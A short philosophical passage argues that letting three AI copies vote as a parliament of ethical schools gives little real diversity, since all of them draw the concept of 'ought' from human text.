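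Having three copies of an AI vote as a parliament of different ethical schools seems a sensible precaution, since an argument that persuades one member may not persuade the others. But although the utilitarian and the deontologist disagree about what we ought to do, both use the concept *ought*, and all three copies learned it from human text. If that concept is parochial, a unanimous vote would not reveal it. A worker bee would add more diversity to the parliament than another school of human ethics.
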